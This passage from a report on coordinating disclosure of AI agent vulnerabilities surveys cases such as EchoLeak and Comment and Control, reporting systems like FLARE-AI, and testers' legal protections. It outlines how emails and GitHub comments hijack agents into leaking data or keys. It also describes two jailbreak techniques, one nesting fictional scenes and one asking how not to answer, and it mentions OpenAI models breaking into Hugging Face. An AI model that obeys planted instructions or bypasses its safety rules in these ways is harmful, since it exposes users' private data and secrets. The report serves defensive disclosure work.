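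Others blame whoever combined the parts unsafely. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, traces a fault in Microsoft's office assistant to a mix of private data, text from attackers and a way to send data out, which he calls the "lethal trifecta". Aonan Guan, a security engineer who hijacked coding agents from three companies, makes a similar argument in SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. Those agents held powerful tools and secret keys in the same place where they processed strangers' text. Guan does not consider the planted text a bug, because the agents are meant to read such text.

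On this view, the model vendor is rarely the company most at fault, since nobody can yet make a model ignore every planted instruction. But the agent maker and the operator often both contribute to the unsafe combination, for example when the maker supplies a mail tool and the operator connects it to a payroll folder.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) spread responsibility most widely. Their Singapore Consensus, a statement on AI safety research with more than 100 contributors, has a companion report on managing the risks of agents. The companion report assigns those risks jointly to developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, and concludes that none of them can make agents secure alone. This is accurate, but using it as a rule for handling reports of flaws would let each company wait for the others to act.

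A tester who finds a fault should tell everyone who can reduce the harm, starting with whoever can do so soonest. She doesn't have to settle which company is responsible before she reports it. Responsibility matters more later, when somebody has to warn the customers. The company that shipped the combined product should normally do this, because it knows who has it.

### Four cases from 2025 and 2026

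#### EchoLeak

In January 2025 the security firm Aim Labs told Microsoft about a fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's mail and documents. An attacker only had to send an employee an email with instructions that could make Copilot gather private data and put it in a web address that led to the attacker's server. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft finished fixing the fault in May and that Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June.

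Microsoft gave the fault the identifier CVE-2025-32711 and a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. Customers did not need to do anything, because Microsoft had repaired the fault on its own computers. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited it.

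The process went smoothly mainly because Microsoft ran the agent, the mail service and the document store, so one private report reached everyone who could fix the fault. The repair still took about four months, longer than the usual embargoes allow.

#### Comment and Control

With help from two researchers at Johns Hopkins University, Guan hijacked Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent by planting instructions in GitHub comments, issues and the titles of proposed code changes. Each agent ran commands for him and then leaked secret keys through GitHub. The attacks on the Anthropic and Google agents needed no action by the victim. For Copilot, a developer had to assign the planted issue to the agent.

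The companies responded separately. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that Anthropic received Guan's report in October 2025 and asked whether the attack could also steal GitHub access tokens. It could, and in November Anthropic raised the attack's severity score from 9.3 to 9.4. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, at first called the Copilot attack a known issue that it could not reproduce. By March 2026 it had paid Guan a small reward but classified the fault as a known architectural limitation. Anthropic and Google also paid Guan small rewards. Guan published the attack in April.

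The repairs were modest. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google had added protective instructions to its agent's prompt but left the agent with the same tools. Anthropic blocked one command, `ps`, which lists the programs running on a machine. Guan thought the attack would still work in principle with different text, though he had not tried a full bypass. He would have preferred Anthropic to give the agent only the tools a security review needs.

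GitHub made one of the three agents and also ran the platform that carried the planted text and held the secrets for all three. Treating the Copilot report as a matter for the Copilot team therefore overlooked GitHub's role as platform operator. A change to how the platform gives secrets to agents might also have protected users of the Anthropic and Google agents, and users of smaller agents, whose makers had received no report. Guan expects the same pattern in agents that read email or workplace chat.

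#### Jailbreaks shared by eight chatbots

The best public record of a multi-company case is CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), which concerns chatbots, not agents. Two people independently reported the jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. One asks the model to imagine a fictional scene and then a second scene inside it, where the rules don't apply. The other asks the model how it should *not* answer a request, then alternates between forbidden and ordinary questions. Almost the same wording worked on many services, and CERT/CC lists eight for the first jailbreak and seven for the second.

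CERT/CC notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. It published its note on 25 April, giving the first five companies 50 days' notice, Meta 38 and X 17. The note lists Microsoft's Copilot as affected but has no entry for Microsoft among the companies CERT/CC notified.

Only DeepSeek has a statement in the note. It called the finding a traditional jailbreak, not a fault in the system's architecture. Its entry for the fictional-scene jailbreak reads "Not Affected", although the note lists DeepSeek among the affected services. The entries for the other six companies read "Unknown", but some may have replied without wanting their replies published, since the note also reports that various vendors supplied statements and changed their services.

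Earlier that year Cullen, who wrote the note, had documented a fault in ChatGPT alone, and that time the vendor thanked the finder and described its efforts to resist jailbreaks. Two notes are too few to show that companies reply less when they share a fault with competitors, but it would be a natural reaction, because the company that comments first is the one named in the headline.

#### AgentCorruption

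On 8 October 2026 Zenity Labs, the team behind the Moltbook campaign, published an attack on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a cloud service for running agents. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes how someone who could chat with one publicly available agent could get that agent's cloud credentials with a single message. Those credentials gave access to every AgentCore agent in the same customer's account and region, including their source code, private conversations, stored memory and keys for other services.

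Amazon Web Services (AWS), which runs AgentCore, does not consider this a vulnerability but has changed the service anyway. The opening step has been harder since February 2026, and according to Zenity Labs, AWS cut back the overly broad default permissions sometime between June and the end of September. Cornelißen points out that only the opening step was new, since cloud engineers have known for years what an attacker can do with stolen credentials and broad permissions.

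AWS may have a fair argument that customers choose which agents to expose and what those agents can reach, but the argument is weaker where AWS supplied the broad permissions by default. The date of the change is also uncertain. A customer who set up agents in May needs to know whether those agents still have the old permissions, and a company that denies there was a fault has less reason to tell that customer.

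| Case | Dates | State of the repair at publication | CVE number or other notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Reported January 2025, published June 2025 | Complete, according to Microsoft | CVE number from Microsoft |
| Comment and Control | First report October 2025, published April 2026 | Partial at Anthropic and Google; a "known architectural limitation" at GitHub | No CVE number or advisory from any of the three |
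| Shared jailbreaks | Companies told March and April 2025, published 25 April | Some services changed | A CERT/CC note without a CVE number |
| AgentCorruption | Changes from February 2026, published October 2026 | Opening step harder, default permissions narrower | AWS does not accept that it is a vulnerability |

### When an agent fault gets a CVE number

A company's security software can use a CVE number to flag a vulnerable version automatically, and the people who run the product can learn from an advisory what to change. The Next Web notes that after Comment and Control, anyone still using an old version of the three agents could easily have missed the danger. Anthropic had updated the security advice in its documentation, but few people reread the documentation for a tool they have already installed.

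Companies seem more willing to assign a CVE number to a missing check than to an agent that obeyed a stranger's instructions. AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), a public bulletin dated 4 August, describes another fault in AgentCore. A signed-in user could put a tool command in the latest message, and the software around the model would run it without involving the model. Two months later, AWS declined to call AgentCorruption a vulnerability, although that attack could expose every agent in an account and the fault in the bulletin reached only the tools already set up for one agent.

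The difference probably comes from how easy the fault is to state. A programmer can add a check for tool commands and then say the new version is safe. But no general rule prevents companies from assigning CVE numbers to prompt injections. Microsoft described EchoLeak as "AI command injection" in its CVE entry. In August 2026, researchers showed that a single malicious GitHub issue could hijack coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* reports that all three companies released mitigations and that Anthropic issued several patches and a CVE number for Claude Code. That is better than Anthropic's response to Guan, and it shows that a company can assign a CVE number to this kind of fault when it wants to.

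CVE numbers are less useful for services that run on the vendor's computers. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* has a dash where the affected version of Copilot should be. Customers can't see which version they are using and can't choose to stay on an old one. Longpre and colleagues write that an outsider may be unable to reproduce a fault once the vendor has changed the service. Still, customers can use a dated public entry to decide which months of old records to search for signs of an attack.

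A CVE number also usually covers one company's product. *AWS AgentCore Harness Bypass Exposed a Cross-Platform Vulnerability Class in Agent Runtimes* (Hayes, 2026) reports that the fault AWS gave a CVE number in August belonged to a class that also affected Google's and Vercel's tools for building agents. Someone who builds agents with Vercel's tools has little reason to read an AWS bulletin. CERT/CC handled this better in its jailbreak note by giving the whole pattern a single identifier, VU#667211, in a machine-readable record with no CVE number. A shared identifier for the pattern, plus a CVE number for each product that needs its own repair, would suit most agent faults.

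The vendor often decides whether to assign a CVE number, because many large companies issue numbers for their own products. A finder who disagrees can take the dispute to a higher authority in the CVE system, a role that Longpre and colleagues say MITRE performs. She can also ask a coordinator to publish a note, and the vendor doesn't have to admit anything for that to happen.

### How a coordinator handles several companies

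Guan contacted three companies himself. Someone with experience and contacts can manage that, but a student who finds a fault in a mail agent may not know where to write, and a company's security team may not want to discuss a competitor's product with her. A coordinator such as CERT/CC can find the right people for her and tell one company that others have the same fault without revealing how their products work.

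Allen Householder of CERT/CC published a formal model of this work, called Vultron, in 2022. Longpre and colleagues consider it particularly relevant to AI because one fault often affects several models or providers. Vultron keeps track of three processes that people tend to mix up in a long email thread:

- **Each company's handling of the report.** A company receives the report, judges it valid or invalid, accepts the work or defers it, and finally closes the case.
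- **The embargo.** Somebody proposes one, the participants agree to it, they may revise it, and it ends.
- **The state of the fault.** The model records whether each vendor knows about the fault, has a repair ready and has deployed it. It also records whether the public knows, whether attack code is public and whether anyone has seen an attack.

The separation is useful because companies rarely respond at the same pace. One vendor might have deployed its repair while another, under the same embargo, is still deciding whether the report is valid. The embargo should end for everybody if the public learns of the fault, attack code appears, or an attack occurs, because it no longer serves its purpose.

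A case quickly becomes more complicated as more vendors are involved. Each vendor is at one of four stages: unaware, aware, repair ready or repair deployed. The three public facts can each be true or false, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. A case with one vendor therefore has 4 × 8 = 32 possible states, and a case with *n* vendors has 4ⁿ × 8. That makes 512 states for three vendors and more than half a million for the eight services in the jailbreak note. A coordinator needs a record of where every company stands, but not a plan for each possible state.

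Vultron treats a repair as either deployed or not, but repairs for prompt injection in agents are usually partial. A coordinator could separately record whether the vendor has contained the damage, for example by requiring approval before an agent sends a file. That question has a yes-or-no answer, and it matters more to users than whether the vendor has finished retraining its model.

#### Releasing together

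When several products share a fault, the companies normally agree to publish on the same day, because if one publishes first, attackers can try the method on the others' products. But the slowest company can delay the rest. The delay matters less with agents, because a company that hosts its own agent can quietly restrict a tool weeks before publication.

The companies need to agree on a date for the warning and on what happens if one of them hasn't finished its repair by then. A sensible default is to publish the warning on that date whether or not every repair is ready, and to keep the working attack text private for longer. Otherwise the company with the least interest in a repair controls when everyone else's customers learn about the danger.

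#### Leaks

Each additional recipient makes the report more likely to leak. If each organisation independently has a 3 percent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 6 percent with two organisations, 22 percent with eight and 46 percent with twenty. The 3 percent is a guess, and real leaks aren't independent, since a rumour at one company encourages questions at another. But such leaks do happen, as when people on or near the defenders' side broke the PHP embargo in October 2026.

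It makes sense to stagger the notices and send the full report first to those who can protect many users at once. Operators who can only switch off a permission don't need the attack text and can receive a short warning later. The notification dates in CERT/CC's jailbreak note look staggered, but the note includes no reason for them, and it is hard to see why X should have had only a third as long as OpenAI to deal with the same prompts.

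### FLARE-AI and the problem of many forms

A tester who wants to tell several companies usually has to fill in several forms. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems, run by AI companies, security coordinators and databases of AI incidents. Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, CERT/CC and several universities. They found five recurring problems:

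1. **Finding the right form.** Many AI researchers didn't know how to report a flaw to OpenAI or Anthropic, and even fewer had heard of coordinators such as CERT/CC.
2. **Knowing what a form covers.** Google, for example, defines four kinds of prompt attack but accepts only three of them in its vulnerability programme.
3. **Supplying useful details.** One form has 7 fields and another has 53, and forms with a similar purpose ask for different information.
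4. **Passing reports on.** Eight of the 12 systems involve some coordination with other organisations, but there is little evidence that AI companies share reports with competitors.
5. **Handling illegal material.** A report about an image generator may include sexual images of children, which may be illegal to possess even as evidence. Few systems explain what to do.

The fourth problem matters most for agents. If a tester reports a fault to one company and that company has a commercial reason to keep quiet, other companies with the same fault may never learn of it.

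FLARE-AI, the open-source system that Longpre and colleagues built in response, lets a reporter send one report to many recipients. It first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which questions follow. The reporter must fill in six fields, and a detailed report can include up to 30. Reports about child sexual abuse material leave the normal process, and the system directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities.

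The reporter can then download the report and deal with it herself, or choose recipients from dozens of AI companies, agencies, databases and coordinators. If she names a model, FLARE-AI adds its developer and other relevant organisations to the list. It sends the report in a machine-readable format through their automated systems or official email addresses. FLARE-AI does not keep a central copy, which makes it a less attractive target for attackers seeking unrepaired faults.

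Nobody has yet shown that FLARE-AI works better than the existing forms. In user sessions, security researchers entered flaws they had already found into early prototypes, and Longpre and colleagues removed sources of confusion such as missing "unknown" options. Longpre and colleagues have not measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports, faster decisions or better coordination, and the experts they consulted came mostly from North America and Europe. Some recipients have committed to connecting their systems to FLARE-AI, but small developers may struggle to do so.

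Two gaps matter particularly for agents. Longpre and colleagues leave for future work the faults that spread through a chain of suppliers, and agents depend on such chains. A list of recipients built from the model's name will include the model vendor, but it could easily miss a small company that wrote a mail connector, and it can't include an operator whom nobody has identified. FLARE-AI also makes it easy to tell many organisations at once, which isn't always wise before they have agreed to an embargo. If eight companies receive the same report, someone still has to get them to agree on a disclosure date. For a serious fault in several products, a tester would do better to write the report with FLARE-AI and send it to a coordinator first.

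### Reaching operators nobody can identify

Sometimes the person most at risk is an operator whose name the tester doesn't know. The agent maker can often email all its customers, and a platform such as GitHub can contact the owner of an account. Testers should try these routes first, but neither works when someone runs an open-source agent on a rented machine and the tester knows only the machine's network address.

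*Who Owns This Agent?* explains why such an operator is hard to find. Outsiders can see what the agent does but not which account pays for its model. The model vendor can see the account and the text that passes through the model, but not most of what the agent does elsewhere. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face contained the attack but had no standard way to discover whose agent it was. This became clear only when the two companies' separate investigations converged.

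The proposed protocol uses a marker to join the two halves. An authorised body, such as a platform's abuse team, puts a distinctive string where the agent will read it, for example an invented returns number in a support message. The body records when the agent reads the text and gives the model vendor the string and a narrow time window. The vendor then searches its records for the string to find the account. If an operator runs software that rewrites incoming text to remove such strings, the body can instead use features that the agent needs for its task, such as an unusual combination of topic and tone.

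A tester who has already attacked an agent may not need a new marker, because her planted text is distinctive and she knows when she planted it. She could give the text and the time to a coordinator, and the vendor could forward a notice to any account whose agent had read the text. After the Moltbook campaign, such a notice might have reached many operators whom Zenity Labs could identify only by IP address. It would also have reached people whose agents read the post and ignored it, but a short notice wouldn't hurt them.

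The method can't find an operator who runs a model on their own computers, and it works only if the vendor keeps records and cooperates. If the tester can't tell which model the agent uses, the coordinator has to ask several vendors, and each one has to search the conversations of customers who have nothing to do with the case. Putting a string in the text of a test is also a small experiment on a stranger's agent, even if the string contains no instructions. The method is probably excessive for a fault that a general public warning can deal with. It makes more sense when one agent is leaking private data and only its operator can stop it.

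### A worked example: the mail agent that leaks a file

Suppose a 30-person architecture firm uses an agent to answer routine mail. The agent can read the inbox, open a shared folder and send messages. The firm has agreed to let a researcher test the agent, and she has put a fake fee schedule in the folder. She emails the firm a question about a building and plants an instruction in the email to send the latest fee schedule to an outside address she controls. The agent sends the schedule to that address.

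The tester reports the leak to the firm at once. Before telling other companies, she installs the same agent in a test copy and changes one part at a time to get some idea of which parts contribute to the leak.

| Set-up in the copy | Files sent in 40 attempts |
|---|---|
| As the firm uses it | 12 |
| A model from another vendor | 9 |
| A clear label on all text from outside | 5 |
| A person must approve attachments to new addresses | 0 |

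The difference between 12 and 9 could easily be chance, so she has no grounds for calling this a fault in one vendor's model. The label seems to help but doesn't solve the problem. The approval step stops the automatic leak because the software holds the message, whatever the model does. An employee could still approve it carelessly. These tests take an afternoon and make her reports much more useful, because each company can see what its own change would achieve.

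| When | Recipient | What she sends | What the recipient can do that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the hour | The firm | What the agent sent, when and where, and which permission to remove | Turn off outgoing attachments and search sent mail for earlier leaks |
| Same day | Agent maker | The attack text, software and model versions, and all four results | Turn on approval for every customer, if the feature exists |
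| Same day | Coordinator | The same report and a list of the companies involved | Open a case and look for contacts |
| After the coordinator has proposed an embargo | Both model vendors | The attack text and the results for their own model, without the firm's name | Add the attack to their tests; probably no lasting repair |
| At the same time | Mail service | A description of the permissions the agent received, without the attack text | Probably nothing, but it could later offer permission to read mail without sending it |
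| Once approval is on, or on the agreed date | Other customers of the agent maker | A short warning that names the permission | Turn off outgoing attachments |

The researcher should tell the firm first, because it can stop the leak in minutes and its clients are the ones at risk. She should tell the agent maker next, because it can protect every other customer. She can wait a day or two to tell the model vendors, since nothing they do that week is likely to make the agent safe. If the test had exposed a real client's plans, the firm would also have to tell that client, and the researcher would delete her copy.

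The tester should ask the agent maker to send the warning to its customers, because it has their addresses. A public post would reach fewer customers and more attackers. If the agent maker needs three weeks to build an approval step, it can switch off outgoing attachments for everyone until then, or at least tell customers how to do so. Some customers will object because they bought the agent to send files. Keeping attachments on is reasonable for a florist but a poor choice for a law firm, and customers can only make that choice if someone tells them about the risk.

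#### If one of them refuses

A refusal by the agent maker would do the most damage. The maker might reply that customers choose their own permissions and that the agent did what the email asked. The researcher would then gain little by arguing about whether this is a vulnerability. AWS narrowed AgentCore's default permissions without agreeing to call the problem a vulnerability, and the researcher can ask for a similar change. If the maker refuses, the coordinator can publish the maker's position along with instructions for turning off attachments. As with any fault that a vendor declines to repair, the coordinator needn't wait for the embargo to end, but should keep the attack text private.

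A refusal by a model vendor changes much less, because the approval step doesn't depend on the model. She records the reply and carries on. The same applies to the mail service.

The firm might also refuse, perhaps because the agent saves it two hours a day. The firm is entitled to risk its own fee schedule, but the folder also holds drawings of its clients' homes. She can explain this to the partners and suggest an approval step as a compromise. If they still refuse, she can ask the agent maker to restrict that tool on the firm's account. She should not name the firm in public, because attackers would then know where to send their email.

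If one vendor wants six more months while the others are ready, the coordinator can offer to keep the attack text private for longer but should still send the warning on the planned date. If a company publishes before the embargo ends, the coordinator should send the warning to everyone that day, including any company that is still deciding whether the report is valid.

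## Legal protection for good-faith testers

A tester who reports a fault to several companies also gives each of them evidence that she attacked an AI agent. They may thank or pay her, but any of them could close her account, sue her or go to the police. Some companies promise not to take legal action against good-faith testers, and some governments limit prosecutions of them. Most of these protections are better suited to testing one company's website than to testing an agent that works across several companies' services.

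### What a tester risks

Computer-misuse law is the most serious risk because a conviction can lead to prison. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, or to intentionally damage one by sending a command. Under the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, it is an offence to make a computer perform a function in order to access data, if the person knows the access is unauthorised.

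Legislators wrote both laws with intruders in mind, and it is unclear how courts will apply them to someone who only writes text. Emailing an agent's public address is little like a break-in, but if the email makes the agent send the tester a private file that nobody gave her permission to see, a prosecutor could plausibly call that unauthorised access.

An account ban is less serious than legal action but easier to impose, because a company can close an account for breaching its terms of service without going to court. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argues that the implicit threat of a ban discourages independent researchers from showing that AI systems are unsafe. A banned researcher may lose access to the model she is studying and be unable to check whether the company has fixed a fault she found.

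Testers could also face a claim under Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. This might apply to a tester who takes apart a protected app to study the software around a model, but typing an unusual prompt probably does not bypass a lock.

Privacy law matters as soon as an agent reveals somebody else's data. In the EU, the tester may then be handling personal data without a legal basis, and the operator may have 72 hours to notify a regulator of a breach. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, notes that some privacy laws don't make clear what counts as a reportable breach. It advises companies to state clearly that they authorise good-faith research, which may help them distinguish a test from a breach.

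#### Why one company's permission isn't enough

A tester might connect her Claude account to a workspace on another company's service and plant an instruction there. Anthropic's promise not to take legal action binds only Anthropic, and its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes systems that a third party owns or runs, even those under an Anthropic web address. The workspace provider could still ban her for planting the text, and a colleague who shares the workspace could object that the agent had read his notes.

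Other vendors set similar limits. OpenAI (2026) accepts reports about risks from MCP connectors, but testers must comply with the terms of any third party involved. Under Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, testers should report faults in OpenAI's models to OpenAI. A tester often can't tell at first which company's layer caused a fault, so she may not know in advance whose permission she needs.

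The tester needs permission from each company whose system she attacks, or a law that protects her against all of them. Even a more generous promise from one vendor wouldn't be enough, because no company can give up another company's right to sue.

### The law in late 2026

#### United States

In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges for good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. They must also use what they learn primarily to make that kind of system, or its users, safer. IBM (2025) uses almost the same definition in its safe harbor.

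The Justice Department's policy on good-faith security research guides charging decisions but doesn't change the law. The department could withdraw it, and it doesn't bind state prosecutors or prevent private lawsuits. The CFAA allows a victim to sue over losses of at least $5,000 in one year, including the cost of investigating an intrusion. A company that pays a consultant $200 an hour would reach that sum after 25 hours. A test that damaged nothing could therefore still lead to a lawsuit if the operator has to replace an agent's passwords and check weeks of its actions.

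The policy's wording also leaves out part of AI research. It protects work on security flaws, which clearly includes showing that an agent leaks passwords. It may not protect someone who shows that a recruitment agent rejects older applicants, because that flaw harms people without weakening the computer's security.

In 2024 the US Copyright Office advised against a new exemption that would have let researchers bypass technical locks to study bias and other untrustworthy behaviour in AI systems. It accepted that the research mattered, but found that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' terms and account bans, which an exemption from Section 1201, the law against bypassing such locks, would not remove. The Librarian of Congress followed this advice in October 2024 and renewed the existing exemption for good-faith security research. These rules last until the next three-yearly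 review concludes in 2027. The Copyright Office's reasoning seems correct, but researchers still face the same terms and bans, and no agency is responsible for addressing them.

Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reviews ten bills on advanced AI in seven states, four of them now law in California, Connecticut, Illinois and New York. The bills regulate large AI developers and create no new offence for researchers, but none contains a safe harbor for security research that uses an AI model.

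Connecticut comes closest to protecting good-faith testers, because it counts an act as a cyberattack only if the access is unauthorised or exceeds the authorisation granted. Developers therefore don't have to plan for authorised tests as cyberattacks, but they can still treat such a test as misuse and ban the tester. Disclose.io, which campaigns for legal protection for researchers, expects the bills' new duties to give developers another reason to refuse ambiguous security requests. It presents this as an inference and points out that AI companies refused such requests before any of the bills existed.

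#### United Kingdom

The Computer Misuse Act has no defence for research in the public interest. Computing's *Government to reform Computer Misuse Act* reports that security minister Dan Jarvis promised one in December 2025 for researchers who comply with certain safeguards. Two months later, the opposition MP Ben Spencer proposed a clause that would have required ministers to review the need for a defence within a year, according to TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026). Its supporters withdrew it after ministers gave assurances about the government's plans, according to CyberUp Campaign's *Latest News*.

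Those plans turned out to be narrow. In The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, people briefed on the proposals describe four limits:

- The defence would cover only scanning of systems connected to the internet.
- The researcher would have to stop as soon as she identified a vulnerability, so she couldn't confirm that it was real.
- She would have to do the work herself and couldn't direct anyone else to do it.
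- She would have to be a British national with an accreditation that about 300 people hold, out of nearly 70,000 in the industry.

Almost no agent test would meet these conditions, because planting an instruction is not scanning, and testers can only find out whether an injection works by letting the agent act on it. The proposals also don't address whether an accredited person who uses an AI agent to run a test has conducted it personally. The Home Office said in May 2026 that it was still refining its proposal.

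The reform is meant to be part of a National Security Bill. This is separate from UK Parliament's *National Security (State Threats) Bill*, which covers organisations involved in threats from foreign powers. Until Parliament changes the 1990 act, a British tester's only dependable protection is authorisation from the system's owner. One researcher told The Record that a senior police officer had said not to worry, because prosecutors would consider the public interest. That may be true, but an employer can't buy insurance based on that assurance.

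#### European Union

No EU-wide law protects good-faith testers from prosecution, so the rules vary by country. Portugal's are among the clearest. According to HackerOne's *A Safer Future for Security Research*, a decree published on 4 December 2025 revised the country's cybercrime law to protect people who help identify vulnerabilities in good faith. The decree took effect on 3 April 2026, according to ECIJA's *New Cybersecurity Legal Framework comes into force in Portugal* (2026).

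The decree can protect a tester who never got the owner's permission, which makes it much broader than the British plan. In return, she must do only what is needed to find the fault, avoid disrupting services or altering data, and earn nothing from it beyond her normal professional pay. She must report the fault immediately to the owner and the national cybersecurity centre. ThaiCERT's *Portugal amends cybercrime law, allowing security researchers to legally test systems* (2025) notes that she must also delete any data she obtained, and must do so within ten days of the repair.

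The decree rules out social engineering, which normally means tricking people into giving away access. A tester who plants a false story for an agent could argue that she has tricked only a program. Her argument would be weaker if the agent repeated the story to its operator, who then approved an action because of it. The ban on altering data causes a similar problem, because a successful injection often makes the agent change or send something. Portuguese courts haven't settled either point, and the decree wouldn't protect her from charges in another country where the agent's servers are.

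Since 2023, Belgium has protected researchers who follow set reporting rules. Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers* mentions a draft German law from November 2024 that would protect researchers who disclose faults to vendors in good faith.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act instead sets reporting duties for companies. Since 11 September 2026, companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting to a national incident response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. For an exploited vulnerability, the company must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of it, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a repair or workaround becoming available.

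An embargo doesn't suspend these duties. If criminals start using a fault on day 20 of a 90-day embargo, the company has to warn the authorities, but not the public, by day 21. A good-faith test doesn't by itself require a report, because the act defines active exploitation as use by a malicious actor without the owner's permission. But a company that mistakes an undeclared test for a crime could send the authorities a false alarm.

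The EU's Cyber Resilience Act probably covers an agent that customers download, but may not cover one that runs only as a web service. It gives testers no legal immunity, but it lets anyone voluntarily report a vulnerability to a national incident response team or ENISA, which is useful to a tester who doesn't trust the vendor.

### What four vendors allow

Because the law gives testers so little protection, vendors' own policies matter a lot. Anthropic revised its public bounty terms on 7 May 2026, and OpenAI launched a bounty for safety faults in March. Google launched its AI bounty in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections and jailbreaks are out of scope. Yet OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* lists two injections that qualify, one that unlocks a door and one that emails an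 attacker a summary of someone's mail. This is probably because Google rewards testers for showing a harmful action, not for getting a model to follow planted text.

| Vendor | Agent faults in scope | Jailbreaks | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Faults in its code and infrastructure, including some in Claude Code | Outside the public bounty; a separate programme takes applicants | After written confirmation from Anthropic |
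| OpenAI | Outside text that hijacks a user's agent and causes harm or leaks data, at least half the time | Outside the public bounty; occasional private campaigns | Its security programme has a route to public disclosure |
| Google | Injections that cause harmful actions or leak data | Outside the bounty | Its AI programme has a route to public disclosure |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | Injections that affect the security of someone other than the attacker | Harmful content goes through a separate process | An outline after the repair; attack details 30 days later |

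The entries on publication for OpenAI and Google come from Longpre and colleagues, who compared reporting systems before OpenAI opened its safety bounty.

All four companies judge a fault mainly by its consequences. Microsoft rates a prompt injection as critical if it steals another user's data without a click from that user, and one level lower if it needs a click. This is sensible, but Microsoft pays at most $8,000 for faults of this type, compared with $30,000 for conventional code injection, even when both are rated critical.

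OpenAI's threshold of 50 percent is harder to defend. The mail agent in the earlier example sent out a file in 12 of 40 attempts. A fault like that in an OpenAI product would miss the threshold, even though an attacker could send several emails to improve the odds. A threshold also makes the result depend on luck. If OpenAI tried an attack ten times and required five successes, an attack that works half the time would fail the check 38 percent of the time. OpenAI could reasonably use a threshold to discourage unreliable reports, but a lower threshold for severe harm would serve users better.

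Faults caused by an operator's settings often fall outside every programme. Microsoft excludes vulnerabilities based on user configuration. Anthropic holds users responsible for the consequences of letting Claude Code edit files automatically. Each exclusion is defensible, but together they leave out many faults that the agent maker and the operator both helped cause.

#### What testers may publish

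Under Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines*, last updated on 20 November 2026, a tester must keep her report confidential and not share it with third parties until Microsoft repairs the fault. This prevents her from using the report to warn another company that has the same fault. She also loses the bounty if she imposes a deadline for the repair. A tester who wants to use a coordinator or a 90-day deadline should settle this with Microsoft before she submits anything.

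Anthropic also asks researchers to stay silent until it gives written confirmation, and sets no deadline for giving it. But it promises never to stop them from reporting similar faults to other companies, and asks them to send each affected company a separate report. This suits agent faults better than Microsoft's rule.

Anthropic's separate jailbreak programme is more restrictive and requires every participant to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers who want to publish freely can instead email Anthropic about a jailbreak, or use its public form if the jailbreak consistently defeats the safeguards on biological threats.

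#### What the companies promise

Anthropic says it will not take legal action against people who, "in our sole determination", make a good-faith effort to follow its policy. Testers must also obey all applicable laws, which makes the promise somewhat circular, because a tester needs it most when the law is unclear. The February 2025 policy also excludes adversarial testing of Anthropic's models, so the promise may not cover someone who finds a jailbreak, even though Anthropic provides an address for reporting it.

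HackerOne lists Anthropic's older disclosure programme, which is closed to new reports, as covered by HackerOne's standard safe harbor. In May 2026, the safe harbor field in the replacement programme's record was empty. This is weak evidence that the protection was dropped, but testers should not assume that it still applies.

Microsoft treats good-faith research that follows its rules as authorised. This protects testers more than a promise not to sue, because it also helps them rebut a charge of unauthorised access. The rules forbid social engineering and any further activity after a successful break-in. Neither OpenAI's announcement of its safety bounty nor press accounts of Google's programme mention protection from legal action, so testers need to check the full programme rules.

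### The case for a safe harbor

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes two commitments for AI companies. Under a legal safe harbor, companies would not sue people who study safety in good faith and disclose their findings responsibly. Under a technical safe harbor, companies would not suspend those people's accounts for this work. Because automated systems can't easily tell researchers from abusers, the paper suggests that universities or other independent bodies could vouch for researchers, and that companies should explain suspensions and hear appeals.

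The second commitment is more original. A promise not to sue helps little if the company's abuse filter closes the tester's account soon after testing starts. In 2025 Longpre and a larger group extended the idea in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which called for disclosure programmes that accept all kinds of flaws, not only security vulnerabilities, and protect the people who report them.

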